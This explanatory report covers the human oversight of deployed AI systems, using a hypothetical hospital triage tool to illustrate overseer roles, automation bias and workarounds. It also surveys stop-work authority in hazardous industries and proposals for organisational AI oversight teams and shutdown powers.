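# Standing human oversight of AI in operation, including stop-work authority and automation-bias monitoring

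## What human overseers are asked to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people, called overseers, monitor an AI system while it is in use and can correct, override or halt it. Organisations rely on it to catch errors that remain after design and testing, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some overseers also use the system, such as a doctor who checks an AI diagnosis before treating the patient. Others only monitor what happens when colleagues use it.

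In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to name people, train them and give them a place in its structure. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a hospital whose ten overseers never prevent any harm has no effective oversight.

### Three jobs around one tool

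In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses an AI tool to triage patients. The tool assigns each arriving patient an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait), based on symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and temperature. A triage nurse sees the level and can change it. The duty manager can suspend the tool, after which the nurses go back to triage on paper. A quality analyst checks whether the nurses defer to the tool when they should not. A workflow observer on the ward records how the nurses work around the tool, for instance by entering a higher pain score than the patient gave because they have learned that this moves the patient up the queue.

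The duty manager holds stop-work authority, the recognised power to halt an activity believed to be unsafe without first getting permission. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists a power of this kind in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It says operators should be able to pause or halt the entire system, without reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. A nurse who changes one patient's level overrides only one output and does not halt the system.

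The quality analyst monitors automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. The override rate, the share of the tool's outputs that the nurses change, can be a misleading measure of this bias. Suppose the day and night shifts each see 1,000 patients, and the tool gives the wrong level to 40 patients on each shift. The day shift changes 50 levels, 10 of which were wrong. The night shift changes 30, all of which were wrong. The day shift has a higher override rate (5% against 3%) but a much lower detection rate, the share of actual errors caught (25% against 75%).

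To calculate a detection rate, the analyst must know which 40 levels were wrong, and nobody knows that on the night. One solution is for the hospital to plant known errors in the nurses' work and check whether they catch them. The EDPS recommends doing this regularly where it will not harm anyone or disturb the operators' performance. It also recommends recording all overrides and periodically testing how operators decide without the system.

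The workflow observer collects workarounds, which are informal practices staff use to get work done despite, or outside, the prescribed use of a system. Workarounds are older than AI: in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions an automated plant whose operators went back to running the process by hand at night unless a manager was there to watch. A workaround may be dangerous, or it may be the only sensible response to a badly fitting tool, and often the observer has to watch the work to tell which. Workarounds can also make the analyst's figures misleading. When a nurse inflates a pain score and then accepts the resulting level 2, the log records agreement with the tool, even though the nurse has overruled it by changing its input.

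### In the loop, on the loop, and later review

A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), distinguish the two by their causal roles. On their account, the person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process generates no output without that person's contribution. The person on the loop is corrective, meaning that they are outside the normal causal chain but can prevent, modify or override its output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this account.

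In the hospital, the nurse is in the loop if patients enter the queue only after the nurse clicks "confirm", and on the loop if the tool fills the queue by itself while the nurse watches a screen. Sending the nurse away would show which applies, because patients would still enter the queue only in the second case.

Neither position guarantees that the overseer exercises judgment. A nurse who clicks "confirm" for every patient without checking anything is still in the loop. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It therefore advises organisations to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even if a human formally decides.

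The phrase "human in the loop" has more than one origin, which explains some of the confusion about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses are used for further training. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that a person can veto the system's actions or that people label its data.

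Reviewing an AI's decisions over time is slower than overseeing each one as it happens. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer who watches many cases for drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and eventually retrains the system. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal or contractual duties. Some harms are visible only across many cases. If the triage tool occasionally rates older women one level too low, each decision may look defensible to the nurse who sees it, and the pattern emerges only in the analyst's monthly table, after the women have already waited. The quality analyst and the workflow observer mostly do this slower review, while the duty manager may suspend the tool because of either something that happened a minute ago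 or the monthly table.

### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the machine missed

Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

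In the emergency department, a nurse might make a commission error by accepting the tool's level 4 for a man with chest discomfort, despite seeing that he is grey and sweating. If the tool also issues sepsis warnings, an omission error might occur when it issues none for a patient whose temperature has been climbing for an hour and the nurse does not look at the readings on the chart. The log will show the wrong level that the nurse accepted, but it may hold no trace of the omission error because there was no warning to accept or reject. An analyst who studies only overrides will therefore miss almost all omission errors, and to find them has to start with the patients who got worse in the waiting room.

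If the tool is more accurate than the nurse on most patients, following it is usually right. A nurse who follows it into an error shows bias only if they neglected available evidence that could have revealed the error. A related problem is complacency, in which the operator becomes less attentive to the automation. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A triage nurse on a Saturday night is likely to face such competing tasks.

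### Bainbridge's ironies

Suspending the tool only helps if the nurses can still do triage without it. Bainbridge identified this problem four decades ago in chemical plants and on flight decks. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can to remove the operator from the process. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

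Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may no longer be good at running it. People also recall quickly only the knowledge they use often, and they learn properly only by acting and seeing the result. Yet something has usually already gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. She also worries that an automated plant relies on the skills of the first people to monitor it, who are former manual operators, and that their successors will never have had those skills.

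Operators are also asked to monitor the automatic system. Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge argues that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody must notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge sees a more serious irony in asking operators to check that the system is doing its job well when the organisation installed it because it does the job better than they do. She writes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement that was not good enough to make the decision should be good enough to overrule the system's.

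Her argument applies only partly to the triage nurse. Nurses do not control a chemical process by hand, so the decay of fine motor control matters little, but the decay of judgement matters a good deal, above all for a nurse who trained after the tool arrived. The "impossible task" is hardest when computer and operator work from the same information, whereas a nurse can see, hear and question the patient and the tool has only numerical data.

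Bainbridge discusses remedies including a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice and, where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, automatic shutdown. She warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Anyone who plants errors needs to consider this risk. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their standby operators.

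### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For the duty manager, this requires a working suspend button and a paper procedure that the nurses can fall back on. Sterz and colleagues contrast real power with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. Suspending the tool at the busiest hour of the week would be painful, but it is still a real option because the manager could do it. The workflow observer has no direct power over the tool, and has indirect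 power only if the reports reach someone who acts on them.

In the paper, epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. The duty manager must learn tonight, rather than next month, that the tool is rating patients too low, and must have some idea of how much longer patients will wait under paper triage. The nurse's access is at risk because seeing the tool's level first can make a person selectively aware of evidence that agrees with it. One possible remedy is cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think first, for example by having the nurse record a level before the tool's level appears.

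Self-control, in this vocabulary, means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through. An overseer can lose it through lack of sleep, or because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reliable systems make inattention worse, because it is rational to focus on other things when a tool performs well. If nothing bad follows for a while, the result is what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The quality analyst reading the four-hundredth unremarkable triage record of the week is as exposed to it as the nurse.

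The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others affected. A duty manager whose superiors judge the department by its waiting times has a reason to leave a doubtful tool running. Accountability may make a nurse more careful, but if the hospital demands a written report only for overrides, the nurse may let a wrong level stand.

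Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A hospital therefore cannot fairly blame the duty manager for a night of bad triage if the suspend button did nothing. Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from conceptual analysis and do not measure whether overseers who meet them prevent more harm. They also deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. The EDPS adopted the list in 2025 but replaced self-control with agency, stressing that operators have agency only if they need not fear consequences from their employer for an override. This change puts more of the burden on the hospital and less on the nurse's ability to concentrate.

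### Control and oversight

So far, this report has used "oversight" to include the power to stop a system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, consider this usage too loose and distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. They call the two together "supervision". Under these definitions, the duty manager who suspends the triage tool is exercising control, while the quality analyst and the workflow observer carry out oversight. The AI Act and Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly, and both count stopping a system and overriding its output as human oversight.

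Oversight and control can overlap. Manheim and Homewood also describe an "active oversight" in which people monitor a system in real time and intervene, which looks much like control. They concede that the classification is partly a choice. They give the example of an automated production line with human quality inspectors, which can be described as a machine plus a separate group of people who oversee it, or as a single system with humans in the loop. In the hospital, this choice affects which figures should be reported. If the nurse is part of the triage system, the hospital should report the accuracy of nurse and tool together. If the nurse is an outside check, it should report how often the tool is wrong and, separately, how often the nurse catches its errors.

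Oversight can prevent harm only if it is backed by some form of control. The analyst may prove that nurses are accepting wrong triage levels from the tool, but future patients will be no safer unless somebody can change the tool, the procedure or the staffing. Even then, human control fails when harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. Patients in triage wait for minutes or hours, which leaves time for a human decision, but a car's fuel injection happens too fast for one.

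Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of supervision. Suppose the analyst reviews 20% of triage decisions and spots half of the errors among them, and the hospital corrects 80% of the errors spotted. If the reviewed cases are typical, the hospital corrects 8 of every 100 errors (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08). Reviewing twice as many decisions would double that figure. Spotting every error in the decisions already under review would also double it, but would demand much more of the analyst.

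## Stop-work authority in hazardous workplaces

Many employers in drilling, refining and construction tell every worker, however junior, that they may halt a job they believe is dangerous. Proposals to give people at AI companies a similar power borrow from this practice.

Stop-work authority goes further than the older right to refuse dangerous work, because it also lets workers halt a colleague's job and sometimes a whole operation. US law protects refusal in narrow circumstances. Occupational Health & Safety's *Stop Work Authority* (2019) recounts the best-known case, in which managers at a Whirlpool plant ordered two workers onto a screen 20 feet above the floor to pick up fallen appliance parts. A colleague had fallen from the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. The two refused, and the managers sent them home without pay. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation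 that protects such refusals.

SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, reported in 2015 that the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, encourages stop-work programmes but does not require them. In most American workplaces the authority therefore comes from company policy or a union contract. The magazine's claim that the law lets any employee halt unsafe work is too broad.

### One stop, from warning to restart

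The *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) sets out the steps for stopping work at SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California that Stanford University runs for the US Department of Energy. Suppose a technician sees a colleague reaching into an electrical cabinet that may still be live. The technician warns anyone at risk and asks the colleague to stop. The colleague must stop safely, even if the hazard is only perceived, and the two then discuss it. If the danger is not imminent, they may resolve it on the spot or take it to the supervisor, who can re-authorise the work.

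The process is longer when the danger is imminent. The technician calls the stop, but the colleague reports the danger to the supervisor, who phones the laboratory and informs the head of department. The building manager puts the equipment in a safe state, using barricades, warning labels or locks to protect people who have not heard about the stop. The supervisor fills in a form, and an associate laboratory director passes the news to the laboratory's director and the Department of Energy's local office. The head of department follows up on the investigation.

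Before work resumes, the supervisor must revise the job's hazard controls based on the investigation. The head of department, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer must all agree to the new controls. The associate director then authorises the restart, and the building manager releases the work. One worker can stop the job, but five people besides the supervisor must approve its restart. Anyone in the process who thinks the restart is unjustified can appeal to the associate director and the chief safety officer, but both have already signed the form.

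Other workplaces have different rules for resuming work after a stop. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) quotes a union agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical that requires consensus with the affected workers before work resumes. A contractor's safety manager described a programme to SHRM in which, if everyone else agrees to resume but one worker still thinks the job is unsafe, that worker moves to another job without penalty.

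### The legal basis

SLAC's procedure is based on a Department of Energy regulation, 10 CFR 851.20, which binds the contractors that run the department's sites. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, gives workers two rights that they may exercise "without reprisal". They may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to them and that they do not have time to go through normal channels. They may also stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger or other serious hazards, provided they do so "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures.

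The offshore rules followed the April 2010 blowout at the Macondo well, which killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. In 2013 the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, issued *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, which requires operators to give everyone on a facility, including contractors, the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, that danger may be to the environment as well as to people. Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately.

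The same rules require each facility to identify one person with ultimate work authority, meaning the power to make final decisions about its operations. Only this person can decide that the danger has passed and work may resume, and someone must record it in writing. Everyone on board must always know who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several rigs or platforms work together, one person must hold it for the entire operation.

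Under California's 2017 rule for oil refineries, how much work a person can stop depends on their role. Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm, and may recommend that the operator in charge shut down a process unit. That operator can then shut down all or part of the unit without asking management. The refinery must record both the recommendations and the shutdowns.

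These legal duties are unsettled. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted stop-work provisions for chemical plants in 2024 and proposed cutting them back in February 2026. Law firms read the proposal differently. Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* reports that it would rescind the provisions, while Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) mentions only lighter documentation requirements.

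### Accidents at sites that already had it

BP and Transocean, the companies running the Macondo operation, both had programmes that allowed any employee to stop work. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that workers who don't clearly understand the risks are less likely to use this authority, because they cannot tell when a major safeguard has failed. The board also objected to allowing stops only when danger is imminent. A well has several barriers against a blowout, so losing one may not put anyone in immediate danger, but the board thought the loss should still justify a stop.

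The United Steelworkers' guide collects this and three other investigations of fatal accidents at companies with written stop-work policies. In 1999, a fire at the Tosco refinery in California killed four workers who were replacing a pipe on a running unit. Management said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The board replied that good planning prevents more accidents than stop-work authority, which people have to use after the job has started, when contractors are already being paid and stopping may mean contradicting a supervisor. At a Colorado hydroelectric plant in 2007, the contract gave stop-work authority to the plant owner's employees but not to the contractor's painting crew working inside the tunnel, where a fire killed five.

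These cases do not show how often stop-work authority succeeds, because the board investigates accidents and a successful stop prevents one. They do show that an employer can blame workers for not stopping work, because the offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop. British and Norwegian law avoids this risk by giving safety representatives powers without a corresponding duty or liability.

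The board had recommended stronger protection against retaliation offshore, but it withdrew its recommendations in 2017 by three votes to one (Barab, *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*, 2017). One reason, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017), was that existing rules already granted stop-work authority without fear of reprisal. Rick Engler, who cast the dissenting vote, later co-wrote the Steelworkers' guide, which argues that the offshore rule gives non-union workers no effective authority. The guide is a union's argument for collective bargaining, but it is right that a rule against reprisal does not remove workers' fear of it.

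### Toyota's cord

Stopping work is much less dramatic in manufacturing. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a defect or cannot finish a task in time pulls a cord, known as the andon cord after the Japanese word for a lamp. A signal lights up, and the team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving while they work on the problem. If they have not fixed it by the time the car reaches the end of the worker's station, that section of the line stops until they do.

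The cord mainly protects the quality of the car, and a worker pulls it first of all to ask for help. The worker does not have to judge whether the problem justifies stopping the line, because the line stops only if two people cannot fix the problem in the next minute or so.

### How often workers stop

The most detailed observations of workers stopping come from a water utility. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork there, including shifts with six repair crews (ten operators in total). More than half of the days observed included a stopped job, and operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs.

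The study counted a stop whenever a crew considered leaving, or decided to leave, a job unfinished at the assigned time, so these figures are not a rate of safety stops. Crews handed jobs over because another crew had better tools, the job needed more people, or it would outlast the shift. They mostly thought of this as finding the best way to get the job done, although it also kept tired or badly equipped people off dangerous work. Nobody asked them to justify it. One operator dismissed the company's "zero harm" motto as just something people say, but added that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

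Written procedures had much less effect. Crews had to complete safety checklists before hazardous jobs, and all but one crew said some items were impossible to comply with. They carried on anyway, since the next crew would have faced the same item. Havinga and colleagues saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. The operator phoned in the problem without opening the checklist.

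Production pressure made crews less willing to leave a job when customers had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole in the road, or when the job was urgent and there was no replacement crew. Operators at the most remote depot, who heard what happened to the jobs they had handed over, talked more about the burden on colleagues.

A high number of stops is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why people stopped work, as with the override rate in the triage example. The safety manager interviewed by SHRM regards frequent stops as a sign of bigger safety problems, whereas at the water utility they helped make stopping easy.

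### Fear, seniority and slow change

People seem more reluctant to stop work when stopping is a formal event. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping depended on workers' circumstances as well as their willingness. Job security, experience and fear of other people's reactions all mattered. A written policy helped by giving workers something to point to when they stopped a job. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, was more critical after interviewing six people in safety-critical industries in western Canada. Formal stops brought bureaucracy and possible reprimands, so workers kept each other safe by talking informally instead. Six interviews for a master's thesis cannot establish how common this is, but a procedure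 with as many signatures as SLAC's could plausibly have the same effect.

Fear of reprisal is strongest among workers who are easy to replace. *Silica Hazards in Engineered Stone Countertop Production* reports on 20 workers in Los Angeles, where those who asked for better protection were threatened with firing or deportation. One had seen a colleague lose his job after asking for masks. In *Occupational Health and Safety Vulnerability of Recent Immigrants and Refugees*, newcomers to Canada said they stayed silent because they were new to the job or worried that an agency would not rehire them. These workers were raising concerns rather than using a stop-work scheme, but stopping a job takes more boldness, so the same fear would probably deter it too.

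Some union contracts try to remove the financial risk of stopping work. A 2021 agreement at the Delaware City refinery protects workers' pay, seniority and benefits even if there turns out to have been no hazard. Cleveland-Cliffs, a steel company, agreed that if it disputes a hazard, the union can take the case directly to an arbitrator while the worker stays off the job.

Slow change poses a different problem because people may never think of stopping. In 2018, a gas well in Oklahoma blew out about three and a half hours after the crew finished pulling out the drill pipe. The crew had not detected fluid flowing into the well, and five people died in the fire. The company had a stop-work policy, but workers who had not noticed the inflow had no reason to use it.

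None of the three studies of stopping compared injuries with and without stop-work authority. The claim that the authority reduces injuries rests on testimony. In IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, for example, a construction safety manager credited the policy for his company's improved figures. Research on a related measure, aviation's crew training, gives some reason for caution. Havinga and colleagues note that the training made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but that studies have not found that the training as a whole improves safety.

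### What carries over to software

All of this evidence comes from physical work, so applying it to AI is an inference. The organisational rules carry over most easily. A hospital can let a nurse or analyst suspend the triage tool without permission, protect them if they are wrong, and name one person who decides in writing when the tool returns to use. California's graded approach may suit software better than giving everyone the same authority, because one stop could affect every customer of a system. Any employee could stop using the system themselves and recommend a wider shutdown to a qualified operator.

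Stopping work also requires another way to get it done. The water crews could hand a job to another crew, and the triage nurses can go back to paper, but a company that has replaced its customer service staff with AI agents may have no alternative. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave records split between two systems, much as a repair crew might leave a hole in the road. Someone has to put things in a safe state, as SLAC's building manager does.

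The legal protection for stopping work is a poor fit for AI oversight. The Department of Energy's stop-work right covers dangers to employees. A related rule, 10 CFR 708, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also protects contractor employees who refuse to take part in something because they reasonably fear serious injury to the public. Neither rule was written for an engineer who thinks a lending model is treating applicants unfairly.

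The biggest difference is that the technician at SLAC and anyone else in the room can see the open cabinet, while the triage tool's low ratings for older women show up only in the monthly figures. "Imminent danger" also poorly describes an error rate that has risen gradually over six months. The hospital could instead set a numerical trigger. For example, it could have someone check a sample of 200 patients each week and suspend the tool if more than 15 were given the wrong triage level, about twice the usual rate.

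## Proposals for standing AI oversight teams

A hospital that checks 200 triage decisions a week needs someone to do the checking and someone responsible for acting on the results. Academics, executives, AI companies and consultants have all proposed such roles, but none of the proposals discussed here gives one team all three jobs of halting work, detecting automation bias and finding workarounds. Most focus on halting work. Some treat automation bias as a possible weakness in overseers without requiring anyone to measure it, and workarounds get little attention.

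### A template for describing overseers

The most detailed proposal is the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. Its main part is a template that an organisation can fill in when it designs or audits its oversight. The organisation describes its overseers' skills, authority (including whether they can halt the system), duties, thresholds for acting and route for escalating problems, separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

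The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, an AI system scores applicants' recorded interviews from 0 to 100 percent. It works from a transcript, so poor audio can lower a score, especially for someone whose first language is not English. The hiring manager gets a warning when the audio or the transcript is bad, and can ignore the score and assess that applicant independently. A technician watches accuracy and fairness figures across all applicants, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness problem. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring.

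Filling in the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The completed version still has gaps. The hiring manager is responsible for getting the task done quickly and reports to a group leader, so the person best placed to spot a bad score also has a reason to let it through. All the overseers intervene at their own discretion, and no error rate requires them to stop the system. Nobody is assigned to decide when scoring may resume, and the template has no entry for that role. If the technician stops the system because one group's scores have dropped, and the compliance officer then finds nothing unfair, it is unclear whose view prevails.

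The radiology example divides the powers more clearly, much as California's refinery rule does. A radiologist can override one result, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups. A clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions, then inform the digital health team and report to the vendor. In air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system at once. Because aircraft cannot wait in mid-air for a decision, controllers must be able to go back to working out flight paths in their heads.

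Members of the research team with expertise in each field completed these examples themselves. The examples show that experts can use the template to find flaws in a design, but they provide no evidence that organisations using it prevent more harm.

The framework describes neither the quality analyst's job nor the workflow observer's, but it could accommodate both because its systemic layer covers changes to the task, the staff and the organisation as well as to the AI. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. An analyst could detect this by comparing acceptance rates before and after a new target.

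### Keeping the power to stop away from the product team

An overseer with formal authority may still answer to someone who wants the system to keep running. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, the executive in charge of data and AI governance at Adobe argues that this is normal in large companies. Ethics officers, data councils and responsible-AI teams can flag or escalate a problem, but the decision to shut a model down usually belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets.

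Adobe's approach gives every AI system a named owner and sets up a central steering committee with authority over escalated problems. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation, so the people who can refuse to proceed do not work for those who benefit from proceeding. The trigger for action, a model doing "something it shouldn't", is vague, and the article does not cover who may restart a model.

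The claim about large companies rests on one executive's experience, and the article includes no case in which Adobe's committee stopped anything. The argument for a separate reporting line is still good, because the conflict of interest it addresses is common elsewhere, including for the duty manager, who is judged by waiting times. But a committee in another part of the company hears about problems second-hand, and may take days to understand what a product engineer saw in an hour.

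Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, makes a similar case about US federal agencies in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*. Sidney wants someone in each agency to be able to halt or narrow the use of a system without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. That person would act when somebody begins to suspect that the agency is using a tool outside the assumptions behind its approval. This trigger comes earlier than "imminent danger" and suits software better.

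Sidney wants agencies to record who chose to keep relying on a tool. A stop-work form records only the stops, so it protects a manager who ignores a warning. Sidney also wants purchasing contracts to secure access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene, since without these the vendor may be the only one able to act. Sidney does not specify a reporting line or a restart procedure.

OpenAI has set out more precise powers, although they apply to training a model rather than using one. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") describes the company's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Before a team starts or continues such training on a frontier model, it must write a safety case, a structured argument that the training is safe enough. A colleague then looks for flaws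 in the argument and writes a dissent, and the team must respond. The reviewers include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

These vetoes are stronger than the powers in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The two documents cover different decisions, so the vetoes may exist alongside the older arrangement. OpenAI was still implementing the new guidelines when it published them.

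OpenAI's arrangement does not meet the Adobe executive's test, because a research vice president has an obvious interest in the run going ahead. Individual vetoes partly offset this, since an interested reviewer cannot outvote the head of safety. The guidelines also hold the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. A team needs a safety case to continue training as well as to start it, so restarting a paused run presumably requires the same reviewers' approval, which is closer to a restart rule than anything in the other proposals.

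### A stop button for every employee

OpenAI reserves its vetoes for senior staff. Some participants in online discussions of AI safety suggest going further by adopting the stop-work authority used in hazardous workplaces, so that any employee of an AI company could halt work they considered unsafe. One supporter called this a dream still several steps away. The suggestion includes no reporting line or restart procedure, and its only trigger is the employee's own judgment.

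A junior engineer may well be the first to notice something odd in a training run. But hundreds of people may have worked on the run, and the engineer usually cannot tell whether the danger is real as quickly as the technician at SLAC can. An AI company could deal with this through a system much like Toyota's cord, in which any employee could pause a run for a few hours while senior reviewers decide whether it may continue.

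The same discussion pointed to a German design guideline under which organisations plan shutdowns in advance. For each scenario, the organisation records who would shut the system down and how, how it would make up for the outage, and how the drawbacks of stopping compare with the harm of continuing. Besides accidents, the scenarios include discrimination that the organisation cannot fix immediately, so an engineer worried about an unfair lending model would have a procedure to follow.

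### New jobs, or new duties in old ones

The article extracted in Briefly's *The salt in the AI cake* proposes seven new occupations. It argues that companies are deploying AI systems without training anyone to govern them, and that they lack people who can question the training data, notice when a model with 95% accuracy has got worse, or explain a decision to the citizen it affected. The article compares adding oversight after deployment to correcting a cake baked with salt instead of sugar.

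Roome and Kirby (2025) are practitioners of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and systems. In *Congratulations! You are now responsible for whatever AI just did*, they went through the list on their podcast, and Kirby thought existing professions already covered most of the seven jobs.

| Proposed job | Task | Where Kirby would place it |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision auditor | Questions and validates an AI system before the organisation introduces it | Assurance |
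| Human accountability architect | Designs processes that keep people responsible as systems become more autonomous | Ethics or systems engineering, possibly as a new role |
| Multimodal interaction designer | Arranges how several AI agents work together under human oversight | Interface design |
| AI risk steward | Monitors systems for drift, declining performance and bias | Risk engineering |
| Responsible AI implementation strategist | Translates between technical and legal teams | Ethics, possibly within the same new role |
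| AI drift and integrity analyst | Tracks performance to find unreliable results before a regulator does | Assurance |
| Transparency and explainability designer | Turns AI decision-making into explanations people can understand | Interface design |

None of these descriptions includes a reporting line, the power to stop a system or a say in restarting it. A decline in the model's performance would at least prompt the risk steward and the drift analyst to act. But both watch the model, and an analyst looking for automation bias has to watch the staff. A triage tool becomes more dangerous if nurses stop checking it, even if its accuracy never changes.

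Roome objected that these are mostly "hats" that people wear within existing jobs. He could imagine a very rich company hiring a dedicated risk steward, but not a small or medium-sized one. Kirby tested such roles by taking the word "AI" out of the job description and seeing whether a familiar job remained. Both still agreed that human-factors practitioners need to learn these functions, and Kirby thought that traditional education in the field was no longer enough.

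Supporters of standing teams reply that a duty goes undone unless a named person holds it. Jibgashvili, in *AI-Enabled Enterprise Workforce*, calls oversight that an organisation designs but never staffs "symbolic control by another name". Jibgashvili proposes a Human Override Owner, who defines when people can override an AI system and exercises that authority when needed. An Exception Judgment Specialist would handle cases in which policy, data and the model's output conflict.

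This reply makes a good case for naming the people responsible for oversight, but a weaker one for making oversight a full-time job. The overseers in the hiring example were formally designated and could still leave a problem to each other, so it must also be clear which of them has to act. But that person can be an existing employee. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) took this approach by giving each system an owner who must respond when monitoring reveals a breach of performance standards or a conflict with the organisation's values or risk tolerance. It also called for a Head of AI with enough authority and resources to coordinate the work.

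Kirby's test is less useful for the power to stop a system. An assurance engineer may already have the skills to judge that a model is failing but no authority to switch it off. The organisation has to grant that power explicitly, whether or not it changes the engineer's title. Titles vary a good deal. Ono (2026), writing for the World Economic Forum, divides the work between an "AI work architect", who designs how people should use AI, and an "AI steward", who focuses more on its outputs and outcomes.

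Even a named person with real authority can't act on an AI system they don't know about. Wallace (2026), Adobe's director of data and AI governance, argues in *Shift Down* that most governance programmes fail because people have to remember to use them. Wallace's example is an engineer who connects a new model to a live system without ever contacting the review committee. Wallace proposes building governance into the company's technical infrastructure. MIT Sloan describes a related approach called "minimum viable governance", which matches controls to the level of risk and builds them into everyday work, with less emphasis on gatekeeping.

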